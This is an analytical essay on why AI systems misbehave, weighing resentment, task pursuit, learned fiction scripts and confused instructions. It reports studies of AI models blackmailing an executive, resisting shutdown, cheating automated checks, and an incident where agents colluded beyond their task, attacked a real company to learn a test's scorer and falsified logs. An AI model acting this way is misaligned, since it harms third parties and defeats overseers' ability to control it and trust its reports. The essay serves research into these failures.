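Turner himself has since argued that instrumental convergence depends on an AI's psychology, meaning anything that affects how it chooses its next action. He compares it to standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. The layout prevents you from having both, but it doesn't determine which door you take. Similarly, the world may make safe plans harder to find or less likely to succeed, but an AI with a strong aversion to harming people could accept a lower chance of success.

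He also applies this to the argument that most plans for achieving something extremely difficult would be dangerous whoever carried them out. Even if that were true, an AI would not choose among plans at random, so predicting what it will do requires some account of which plans it considers and which it rejects.

The mathematics shows that the prediction does not depend on specifically human motives. The hospital robot has no pride, resentment or love of rank, but staying on would still help it achieve most of the goals we might give it. However, the robot also cares about the distant future, reliably chooses the best route to its goal, and has a goal that nobody has shaped to make it accept shutdown. An AI could have all of these features without being at all like a person, and whether a particular AI has them depends on how its developers built and trained it.

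## Political attitudes that language models learn from human writing

Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by or about people who feel cheated, overworked or oppressed. This writing records what people complain about, the words they use and what they do next. A model can copy this pattern without the evolutionary history that produced it in people, which weakens Yudkowsky's premise that an instinct such as retaliation will not appear in source code by accident.

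Yudkowsky's footnote about an AI that retrieves "punch back" from human literature came close to this possibility, but he expected such a crude system to ignore the context. Current models are much better at matching a reaction to a situation. In a story, they will have an insulted duke demand a duel and an insulted toddler cry. They are most likely to produce a grievance where a person would have one.

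### How a model comes to play a character

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Given part of a document, the model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If it assigns the actual next word a probability of *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, and training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty. Suppose a story begins "After six years of unpaid overtime, Maria was", and the next word is "furious". A model that assigns "furious" a probability of 0.01 gets a penalty of 4.6. If it learns the connection between unpaid work and anger and raises the probability to 0.2, the penalty falls to 1.6.

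Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that keeping track of characters' emotions probably helps a model predict human writing, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. To do this, the model needs some internal record of which emotion a character feels and what usually follows from it, but it needs no emotions of its own.

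In the next stage, post-training, developers use example conversations and feedback to make the model respond as a helpful assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a novelist and the assistant to a character in the novel, which researchers call a persona. Developers cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model also relies on what it learned about people and fictional characters. For example, developers may have trained the assistant to summarise reports without including a case where a manager repeatedly rejects a good summary, but human writing contains many accounts of how people react to such treatment.

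A learned script is a pattern of speech or action that a model reproduces because it is common in the training text. Some scripts come from writing about people, such as an overworked clerk starting to talk about unions. Others come from writing about AI. If the training text contains thousands of descriptions of AIs resisting being switched off, and a model's instructions begin "You are an AI assistant", the model may predict resistance as the most likely continuation.

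### An experiment on what models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch. Each has 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial models. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most text about AI, along with passages about villainous non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. These AIs behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

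The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents for each. The other 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents, so they test whether what the models learned carries over to new situations.

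| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The text about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised the rate by only 6 percentage points in the matching scenarios and not at all in the others. Removing text about AI lowered the rate, but the filter took out neutral discussion of AI as well as stories about villains, so we can't tell which removal mattered.

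A model choosing at random would pick the bad option 50 per cent of the time, so the first and third models had little preference either way. Ordinary web text seems to have weakened a preference for the good option, which the second model had and the first largely lacked. It would be an exaggeration to say that the text taught the first and third models to rebel.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effect persisted after this training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly in 9 per cent of the matching scenarios, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary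 text. The researchers suggest that training may correct a bad habit more easily when the model represents that habit clearly.

The results are multiple-choice answers from small models, and the cost of training limited the study to one full run of each kind. The scenarios also do not measure resentment, because the bad options help the AI survive, gain resources or keep its goals, and an AI could choose them without anger.

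### Agents with tedious jobs

An experiment on working conditions comes closer to the human version of a grievance. Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, told language models that they were "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things independently:

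- *The work.* The manager either accepted the summary quickly, with clear comments, or sent adequate work back five or six times, saying only that it still did not fully meet the requirements.
- *The pay.* After the task, the workers learned either that everyone had earned the same or that pay was unequal. The reason for unequal pay was performance, a coin toss or favouritism towards a system operated by a human.
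- *The manager's manner.* The manager was either respectful or curt.
- *The stakes.* Some models read that poor performers might be shut down and replaced, and others read nothing about consequences.

The models then answered a political questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7. Those that had done the repetitive work expressed more doubt about the legitimacy of the system, and the largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to trade unions and redistribution, but the other two models did not. In the tweets and opinion pieces the models wrote afterwards, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were among the words most typical of those that had done the repetitive work.

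The shifts were small, about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. Hall, Imas and Nguyen also report them in standard deviations, where the largest is 0.6, which researchers usually regard as medium to large. A shift can be small on the scale but large in standard deviations if a model gives nearly the same answers every time. When answers have a standard deviation of only half a point, a shift of 0.3 of a point is 0.6 standard deviations.

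Unequal pay and a rude manager made little difference, which fits poorly with human resentment. According to the theory of anger that Sell and colleagues tested, people get angry at signs that others place too little weight on their welfare. Underpayment and rudeness from a boss are both such signs, so a model with something like the human anger system should have reacted to both.

The repetitive condition complicates the comparison, because rejecting good work without explanation is also disrespectful. The rejections also recurred throughout the task, whereas the pay announcement appeared once, at the end. A system that continues a text is probably influenced more by a scene that fills most of it than by one sentence. A clearer test would give every model six rounds of revision, with useful explanations for half of them and none for the rest. The models would be responding to something like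 unfairness if only the unexplained rejections changed their answers, but length or repetition would be enough to explain an equal change in both groups.

In a further 320 sessions, models wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. New instances then read these notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, instances given notes from the repetitive version still gave more radical answers, although the notes rarely mentioned politics. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro told its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways of raising complaints, and recommended simply doing the task if there were none.

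Resentment is by definition lasting, and without notes a language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. A company that lets its AI agents keep working notes therefore gives any complaint in them a way to last. But Hall, Imas and Nguyen measured only what the models said about politics, and did not test whether the models worked less hard or sabotaged anything. They also found signs in the output that models recognised they were in a study of exploited workers, and such models may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

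### Blackmail and stories about evil AI

The best-known example of behaviour that language models may have learned from human writing is blackmail in tests that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025. In a typical version, an AI at a fictional company reads emails revealing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the published study, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

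These numbers do not measure how often AIs blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers gave the models a goal, a threat and a secret, and Anthropic says it has not seen the behaviour in real deployments. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who later said that the point was to have something visceral to describe to policymakers. A scenario that makes a gripping story also resembles the gripping stories in the training text, so it is a good place to look for scripts the models have learned.

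In 2026, Anthropic offered an explanation for Claude's blackmail attempts in a short post and a longer technical one, both titled *Teaching Claude Why*. In the longer post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. On X, the company said it believed that the behaviour originally came from online writing in which AIs are evil and want to preserve themselves (quoted in Alexandra Leistner, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, Euronews).

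Their argument starts from a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, and almost none of it involved an AI using tools such as email. When such a model finds itself alone with an inbox and a dramatic secret, they think, it takes the instructions for the start of a story and falls back on what AIs usually do in stories. Two findings support this:

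- *The AI's name.* In a related test, where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the character called Claude more than it had improved AIs in general.
- *Better stories.* The researchers trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AIs, which did not specifically concern blackmail, and it misbehaved less. In a larger experiment, such stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

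Both findings make it likely that Claude's expectations about AI characters affect what it does, but neither shows that evil-AI fiction produced those expectations. Training can reduce a bad behavior regardless of where the model learned it. Claude might also have learned about blackmail from crime novels and news reports, where humans do it. To test the fiction hypothesis directly, Anthropic would have to train a large model without evil-AI fiction and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. The closest existing model is the filtered one from Tice and colleagues, which is too small for a realistic version of the test.

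Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether later training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour. They think this unlikely, partly because a model became better behaved when they continued its reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. But they used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about whether training on programming or other practical work contributed.

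Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model starting with Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in this test. The result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Good behavior on one test also doesn't guarantee good behavior on others. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four further kinds of failure in leading models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

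Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a temptation similar to blackmail lowered its average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement. Nobody in those conversations tries to shut the AI down, so this result is hard to explain if the model merely learned to avoid blackmail. The model seems to have learned what sort of character the assistant is, and to have applied this when the assistant faced its own dilemma.

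### When a fear helps to bring about its object

People write down what they expect of AIs, and developers train AIs on that writing. A society that expects AIs to revolt will write more about revolts, which may make its AIs slightly more likely to revolt. Tice and colleagues call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. If it occurs, the argument from projection needs a correction, because that argument treats the expectation of a revolt as unconnected with what AIs would do. The expectation would be weak evidence that AIs will revolt, because it would be one of the causes.

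Serious warnings, like novels, could have this effect. The training text includes essays arguing that any capable AI will resist shutdown to achieve its goals. A model might resist because it reasoned that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals, or because it learned from many such texts that AIs resist. Its explanation might be the same in either case.

These findings don't mean that people should stop publishing warnings. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it, so the training data still describes the danger. The documents also work when developers add them late. When they appeared only in the last 1 per cent of the initial training, at about a tenth of the usual quantity, the rate after post-training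 was 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when they appeared throughout. The models scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

### From wrong answers to world domination

Models can also produce tyrannical statements after training that has nothing to do with power. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and its answers to unrelated questions then included claims that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

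Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced the same kind of change in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained some copies on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. Asked about goals and intentions, the altered models gave answers that were hostile to humans and expressed a wish for power. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful, the original models averaged 0.07, those trained on insecure code 0.39 and those trained on wrong trivia answers 0.71. These scores exaggerate how harmful a typical answer was, because the researchers counted only the worst of ten answers to each question.

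One explanation is that training can make a model give wrong answers either by changing what it says about each fact separately or by changing the kind of character that is answering. A character who misleads people on purpose will get all 800 questions wrong at once. In human writing, such characters are often villains, who often want to rule the world, so the model picks up that ambition along with the wrong answers. If human authors usually made their villains lazy, the same training might have produced a lazy AI.

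On this explanation, a model can learn a script for tyranny without an evolved taste for power or a calculation that power would be useful. The script may also be fairly shallow, since the full-sized trivia model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.18 after the researchers retrained it on correct answers. The smaller models recovered less well, and they described themselves as harmless while still giving harmful answers. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AIs did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, so a good character from early training can still give way to a bad one.

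### Desperation and anger inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the internal patterns behind such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result is a pattern, called a vector, that represents what is distinctive about an emotion such as "desperate" or "calm". Researchers can test whether the pattern affects what the model does by adding the vector to the model's activity while it works, which is called steering.

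The researchers tested this steering in a blackmail scenario, using an early version of the model because the finished one usually recognises the test. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 72 per cent when they strengthened the "desperate" pattern and fell to zero when they strengthened the "calm" one. These patterns therefore influence the model's choices, at least when researchers strengthen them artificially.

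A little anger increased blackmail, but a large amount reduced it, because the model stopped planning and told the whole company about the affair. It then had no leverage over Kyle. An agent that only wanted to stay in operation would have kept the secret to bargain with, so the angry model behaved much more like a person who wants to hurt an offender whatever the consequences.

It still falls short of resentment, since the researchers found no sign that the model carries an emotional state forward in persistent internal activity. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including other people's. For example, the "desperate" pattern rose sharply when the model read Kyle's plea to keep the affair private. The model can write consistently about a grievance because it can look back at earlier parts of the conversation, where the grievance is recorded. To keep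 a grievance beyond one conversation, it would need something like the notes in the overwork experiment.

Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything. The similarity to human emotion may also be superficial. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether these computations can teach us about those in biological brains.

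### Whether a role can be a motive

Many people would describe this as role-play. Hall, Imas and Nguyen mostly agree, and quote a post on X that calls Claude one of the fictional protagonists in a story the model writes. On this view, the overworked agent is producing the kind of text an overworked worker would write, and has no opinions about trade unions. In another setting, it would write as a contented shareholder.

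Even if an AI is only playing a role, that makes little difference to the victim. An actor playing a murderer uses a blunt dagger, but an AI with access to a real email account sends real emails. The Next Web remarks that Kyle would receive the same letter whether it came from a wish to survive or from a statistical pattern that imitates one.

A script learned from fiction could also be a motive. Suppose a young man learns from novels and songs that a gentleman must answer an insult with a duel. He has no personal reason to fight, and in another century he would have ignored the insult, but he may still risk his life. We would say that he has a motive and is not only playing a role, because the idea governs what he does across many situations, even when he could lose a great deal by following it.

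A model's script therefore works as a motive, like the duellist's code, if it appears in many settings, persists when the wording changes, and leads the model to try another way when the first one fails. The evidence so far is mixed. Blackmail appeared in models from several companies, and the effects of text about well-behaved AIs survived post-training. But giving the AI a different name changed how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, and the workers' political views moved by a fraction of a point. Most of these tests were also short, so they show little about whether a model would stick to a grievance over months of work.

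The role-play reading is most useful for choosing a remedy. If an agent complains because its situation resembles a story about exploited workers, its operators can make the situation less like the story, for instance by having the manager explain each rejection. This might work even if the AI has no welfare. Higher pay, which might satisfy a human worker, made little difference in the experiment.

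### What reinforcement learning does to a script

Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, which could weaken the scripts that models learn from human writing. An agent rewarded for finished work gains nothing by composing speeches about its oppression. But training has little direct effect on behaviour that never comes up during it. If none of the practice tasks involves a shutdown or an unfair manager, the script for that situation may remain much as it was. Anthropic found something like this when it ran a small version of its older, conversation-based safety training. The rate of misconduct in the blackmail-type tests fell only slightly and then levelled off.

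Good scripts can also survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, some of which had been trained on documents about the constitution, and gave them all reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The versions that started out better behaved remained better behaved than the others. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so nobody knows whether the differences between their models would survive long training on programming or business tasks.

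Training could also strengthen a bad script if the script earns rewards. Sofroniew and colleagues gave their model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly but could pass by cheating the automatic checks. It cheated in about 70 per cent of cases with "desperate" turned up strongly, and in about 10 per cent with "calm" turned up. Suppose a developer rewards every solution that passes, and 500 attempts are desperate and 500 are calm. The desperate attempts would earn 350 rewards and the calm ones 50, so training would favour whatever goes on inside the model during the desperate attempts. The model would then use a pattern borrowed from human stories because it works, though no experiment has shown that this happens in practice.

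Developers might not notice. In the researchers' example, the desperate model cheated while writing calmly. If a developer penalised angry or frantic language, the model might stop using it but behave the same way.

Anthropic's post-training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the emotional patterns "spiteful" and "obstinate", which should make a vengeful AI less likely, but increased "brooding" and "gloomy". Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop offering it. Before post-training, it replied that it would accept the decision and had no strong sense of self-preservation. Afterwards, it wrote that there might be "something unsettling about obsolescence". Developers who want an honest and thoughtful assistant may therefore get one that is sadder about being replaced, at least in what it writes.

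A superintelligent AI would presumably know that it learned its political attitudes from human writing. Knowing this might not free it from them, since people who have read about the evolution of anger still lose their tempers. If the AI could edit itself, it would judge each attitude by the goals it had at the time. An AI that wanted only to count grains of sand would delete a habit of brooding over insults, because the habit wastes time. But if training had made revenge one of its final goals, the AI would have no reason to remove that goal, even if it knew that the idea came from a novel.

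## Telling the explanations apart in observed behaviour

An AI may ignore an order to stop for several reasons, and an onlooker would see the same behaviour in each case. Suppose a company's AI agent has to send out 4,000 invoices by Friday. On Thursday its supervisor tells it to stop, and it carries on. It may resent the supervisor, or it may expect to miss the deadline if it stops. Perhaps its instructions read like the opening of a story about a machine that defies its boss, and it is continuing the story. Or it may mistakenly think that the order to finish by Friday outranks the order to stop.

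These explanations lead to different predictions about what would get the agent to stop.

| Explanation | Why the agent carries on | What should change its behaviour | What should make little difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resentment | It is angry about how people treat it | Better treatment, such as an apology or a say in its work | A later deadline |
| Pursuit of a task | Stopping would leave the task unfinished | Removing the goal conflict, for example by letting it finish first or giving the rest to a copy | An apology |
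| Learned script | The situation resembles stories in which machines defy people | A different story frame, with the same facts presented as office routine | A later deadline, if the drama remains |
| Misunderstood or conflicting instructions | It has misjudged which order counts | A clearer instruction that states which order comes first | An apology |

The supervisor would have to change one thing at a time to learn which change worked. If she replaced "Stop that now" with "Please stop, even if some invoices go out late", her order would be kinder, clearer and less like a scene from a thriller all at once. Testing the four remedies in every combination takes 16 versions of the situation, or 8,000 runs if each version is run 500 times. Researchers can do that with a simulated office, but not with an incident that has already happened.

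### The shutdown tests of 2025

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. A model that allowed this could not hand in its answers, and some models interfered with the shutdown to carry on. According to a write-up published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 23.4 per cent of 1,000 runs, although Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

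Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for a more ordinary cause than a wish to survive. They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version about 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
| --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
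| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure makes Gemini's behaviour look worse than it was, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. If it first saved its work or tried to hand it in early, the run counted as a failure. When Gemini failed despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task, or at least not to lose its progress.

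The last version in the table removes the goal conflict without making any instruction clearer, and that was enough for the model to comply. The warning about wiping the model made no difference, though it should have provoked any strong wish to survive. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, about 500 each, with and without the warning.

A model that stops resisting after a clearer instruction may not have been confused. Suppose the four explanations are equally likely at first, and a clearer instruction would end the resistance with a probability of 0.95 if the model was confused, 0.5 if it was pursuing its task, 0.4 if it was following a script and 0.1 if it was resentful. If the resistance then ends, the probability that the model was confused is 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or 49 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for pursuit of the task, 21 per cent for the script and 5 per cent for resentment.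 I made these numbers up, but any plausible ones would count heavily against resentment and much less against pursuit of the task.

In these tests, the two leading explanations are also hard to separate in principle. Gemini was working on the maths problems because a user had told it to, so its task and its instructions were the same thing. Palisade's researchers agree that the models resisted largely to finish the task, and say they never claimed that the models had a general drive to survive.

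Palisade's researchers dispute how much the clearer wording shows. In their experiments, it reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own set-up and found it worked less well than theirs. They concluded that the behaviour depends so heavily on wording that the test can't be used to tell whether a model also has a mild preference for staying on. Palisade's researchers argue that in any such experiment, someone who searches for long enough can find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, and probably one that produces it, so it matters how long the experimenters searched. They say they found the resistance almost at once.

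A participant in a one-week BlueDot project later repeated part of the work with o4-mini. With Palisade's wording, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs (95 per cent confidence interval: 8 to 22 per cent). With wording modelled on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, it resisted in none of 100. This is a useful check from outside both organisations, but zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Even zero in 1,000 would be compatible with a rate of 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 cases in a million shutdowns.

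These results are good news for anyone who feared that the models wanted to live. They are less reassuring for anyone worried that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, because that argument predicts roughly what happened. The models had a task, some of them acted to prevent a shutdown that would interrupt it, and a stronger instruction outweighed their reason for doing so. An AI given a different task each day could conclude each time that it should avoid shutdown, without having any lasting wish to survive.

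If models reliably obey one sentence about priorities, though, developers can put that sentence at the top of every job. But that sentence covers only shutdown. A model might find that misleading a colleague also helped with its task, and its developers would have to foresee this or write a much broader rule, such as never doing anything they would forbid if they fully understood it. The tests don't show whether models would obey a rule that broad, and an incident the following summer gives some reason to doubt that they would.

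### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

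Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written and done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judge that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

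The agents became interested in the scorer because of a fault in the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness does not let anyone in. Cotra says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that training had made the agents very persistent, even when a task looked impossible. Many of them therefore looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would check how they had got those answers and fail them, so they went to Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the answers they already had would have been enough.

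*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) calls the attack "rogue" in its headline and describes agents that "escaped its control" in a caption. Both phrases fairly describe OpenAI's loss of control, but "rogue" also suggests disloyalty, and "escaped" suggests that the agents wanted to get free. The investigators found instead that the agents were trying to get a pass mark on OpenAI's own test. Students who steal a marking scheme break the rules, but they still want the mark and have not rejected the examiner's right to award it. By that standard the attack was not a rebellion, though it was much more harmful than most exam cheating.

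Resentment explains very little of this behaviour. In a short summary, Greenblatt (2026) lists the reasons agents gave for joining in. The most common was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Others were to find solutions to particular tasks and to obtain shared equipment or login details. None of these is a grievance, and the tasks would still have been impossible if OpenAI had apologised.

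Misunderstanding explains less here than in the shutdown tests. The agents were badly wrong about the scorer, and an accurate description of it might have prevented the attack. But they had clear instructions that only the specified weakness counted, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was unethical and outside their task. A clearer rule would probably not have helped agents that were already working hard to get round a clear one. Some agents may have been confused about whose requests to follow, since a researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

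Pursuit of a task best explains the agents' behaviour, and a rough calculation supports this. According to Cotra, the overwhelming majority of agents using the message board had impossible tasks. If the figure was 90 per cent, and 35 per cent of all agents had such tasks, then an agent with an impossible task was about 17 times as likely to use the board as one with a possible task (0.90/0.35 divided by 0.10/0.65). Part of this difference could arise because agents with possible tasks finished sooner and had less time to find the board.

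#### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents did things that an agent concerned only with its own task would not do. They volunteered for experiments that would end or endanger their own runs so that the group could learn more about the scorer. The others would get the results only after the volunteer had finished, so the results could not help the volunteer pass.

Many volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out of time or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One with plenty of its budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects were probably close to nothing, so a sacrifice was rational. The agent that had proposed one line of experiments eventually withdrew from a risky experiment, after estimating that it had more than a 10 per cent chance of ruining its run and would add little to what the group already knew. This resembles calculating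 when resisting shutdown is worth the risk, but a purely selfish calculation would never have favoured helping, however small the risk.

Wijk and colleagues attribute part of the behaviour to a general inclination to help "peers". Other models seem to have a similar inclination. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which AI models acted to preserve one another, and did so more when they had information that other models were present. The researchers suggested the models might be copying patterns from human data, in which people protect those they care about, or have a general aversion to harming other agents.

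A learned script could also explain how the ExploitGym agents talked. They urged one another to make a "sacrifice", and one told a volunteer to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game word for dying without a second chance. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, compares the volunteers to surrounded soldiers who try an escape route so that their comrades can hear whether the enemy is guarding it. He also mentions the objection that such talk treats the AIs too much like people. His comparison is accurate about who took the risk and who gained the information, but it also suggests courage and comradeship, and the agents' words are poor evidence of either.

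If human writing did shape this behaviour, the agents seem to have learned loyalty to each other more than hatred of the humans who control them. This matters for prediction because treating such agents better would not obviously make them less willing to help each other cheat, and each agent would have more peers to help if more of them worked together.

The incident also weakens the argument that models behave badly in tests only because the scenario prompts them to. In his essay for Human Progress, Maarten Boudry calls the staging of Anthropic's blackmail test ludicrous, because every detail pointed the model towards blackmail. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romance novel. The ExploitGym agents were given no such scenario, only a technical exercise that happened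 to be impossible, so any resemblance to a rogue-AI story came from the agents.

To measure how much of the behaviour each explanation accounts for, researchers would have to rerun the exercise with some tasks repaired and with the messages between agents rewritten as dull technical notes. The outside investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

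### How far to trust the evidence

An AI's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. The same learned process produces a model's reasoning and its actions, and the reasoning can leave out something that affected the action. Sofroniew and colleagues' "desperate" model wrote calmly while it cheated, so an investigator who read only its writing would have missed what made it cheat. The reasoning can also include something that didn't affect the action. An agent could write about sacrifice because the other agents did, and could have carried out the same experiment without mentioning it.

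In the Hugging Face case, the investigators relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they worry that this made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but could not rule this out. Some of the agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. As far as the investigators could tell, these agents did this to fool the scorer and only rarely to deceive people.

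Models may also behave differently because they notice that they are being tested. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. It did so in 33 per cent of its non-compliant runs with no advance instruction, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of non-compliant runs after an instruction to allow shutdown. A model that takes the shutdown for a puzzle may resist because it thinks the experimenter wants a clever way round it. Another may behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. Removing the signs of a test would therefore make the first model look safer and the second look more dangerous.

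One act can also have several causes, and then it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. Suppose an agent defies an order in 20 runs out of 100. Removing the goal conflict alone brings this down to 2, and presenting the situation less dramatically alone brings it down to 5. The reductions are 18 and 15, which add up to more than 20. In at least 13 of those runs, the agent defied the order only because both the conflict and the drama were present. If two research groups each tested one of these changes, each could conclude that it had found the real cause.

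The four explanations also describe what motivates an agent at the time, not how it came to be that way. METR's investigation did not cover the training that produced the ExploitGym agents' persistence. According to The Decoder, METR thinks full investigations should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the underlying cause. Such investigations could take weeks or months. If a developer only repaired the impossible tasks, agents would no longer have the same reason to attack, but they would be just as persistent the next time they met an impossible task.

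### Safeguards and the "adversarial attitude"

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected to what he called the "adversarial attitude", which means worrying about an AI as we would about a person we suspected of planning rebellion or betrayal. He thought it led people to write ever longer orders with ever more exceptions, hoping to leave a hostile servant no loophole.

Yudkowsky pictured a wish as a region in a space of possible interpretations. Interpretations near the centre give the person what he meant, while those near the edge fit only his words. A djinn with wishes of its own is drawn towards the edge, while a golem lands in the wrong place because it can't tell the centre from the edge. A person who decides to cross a road doesn't have to worry about paving it over by mistake, because the understanding that produced the decision also interprets it. Yudkowsky wanted programmers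 to build this understanding into the AI, along with the concerns behind it, so that the AI would form the same wishes itself. He called this "unity of will".

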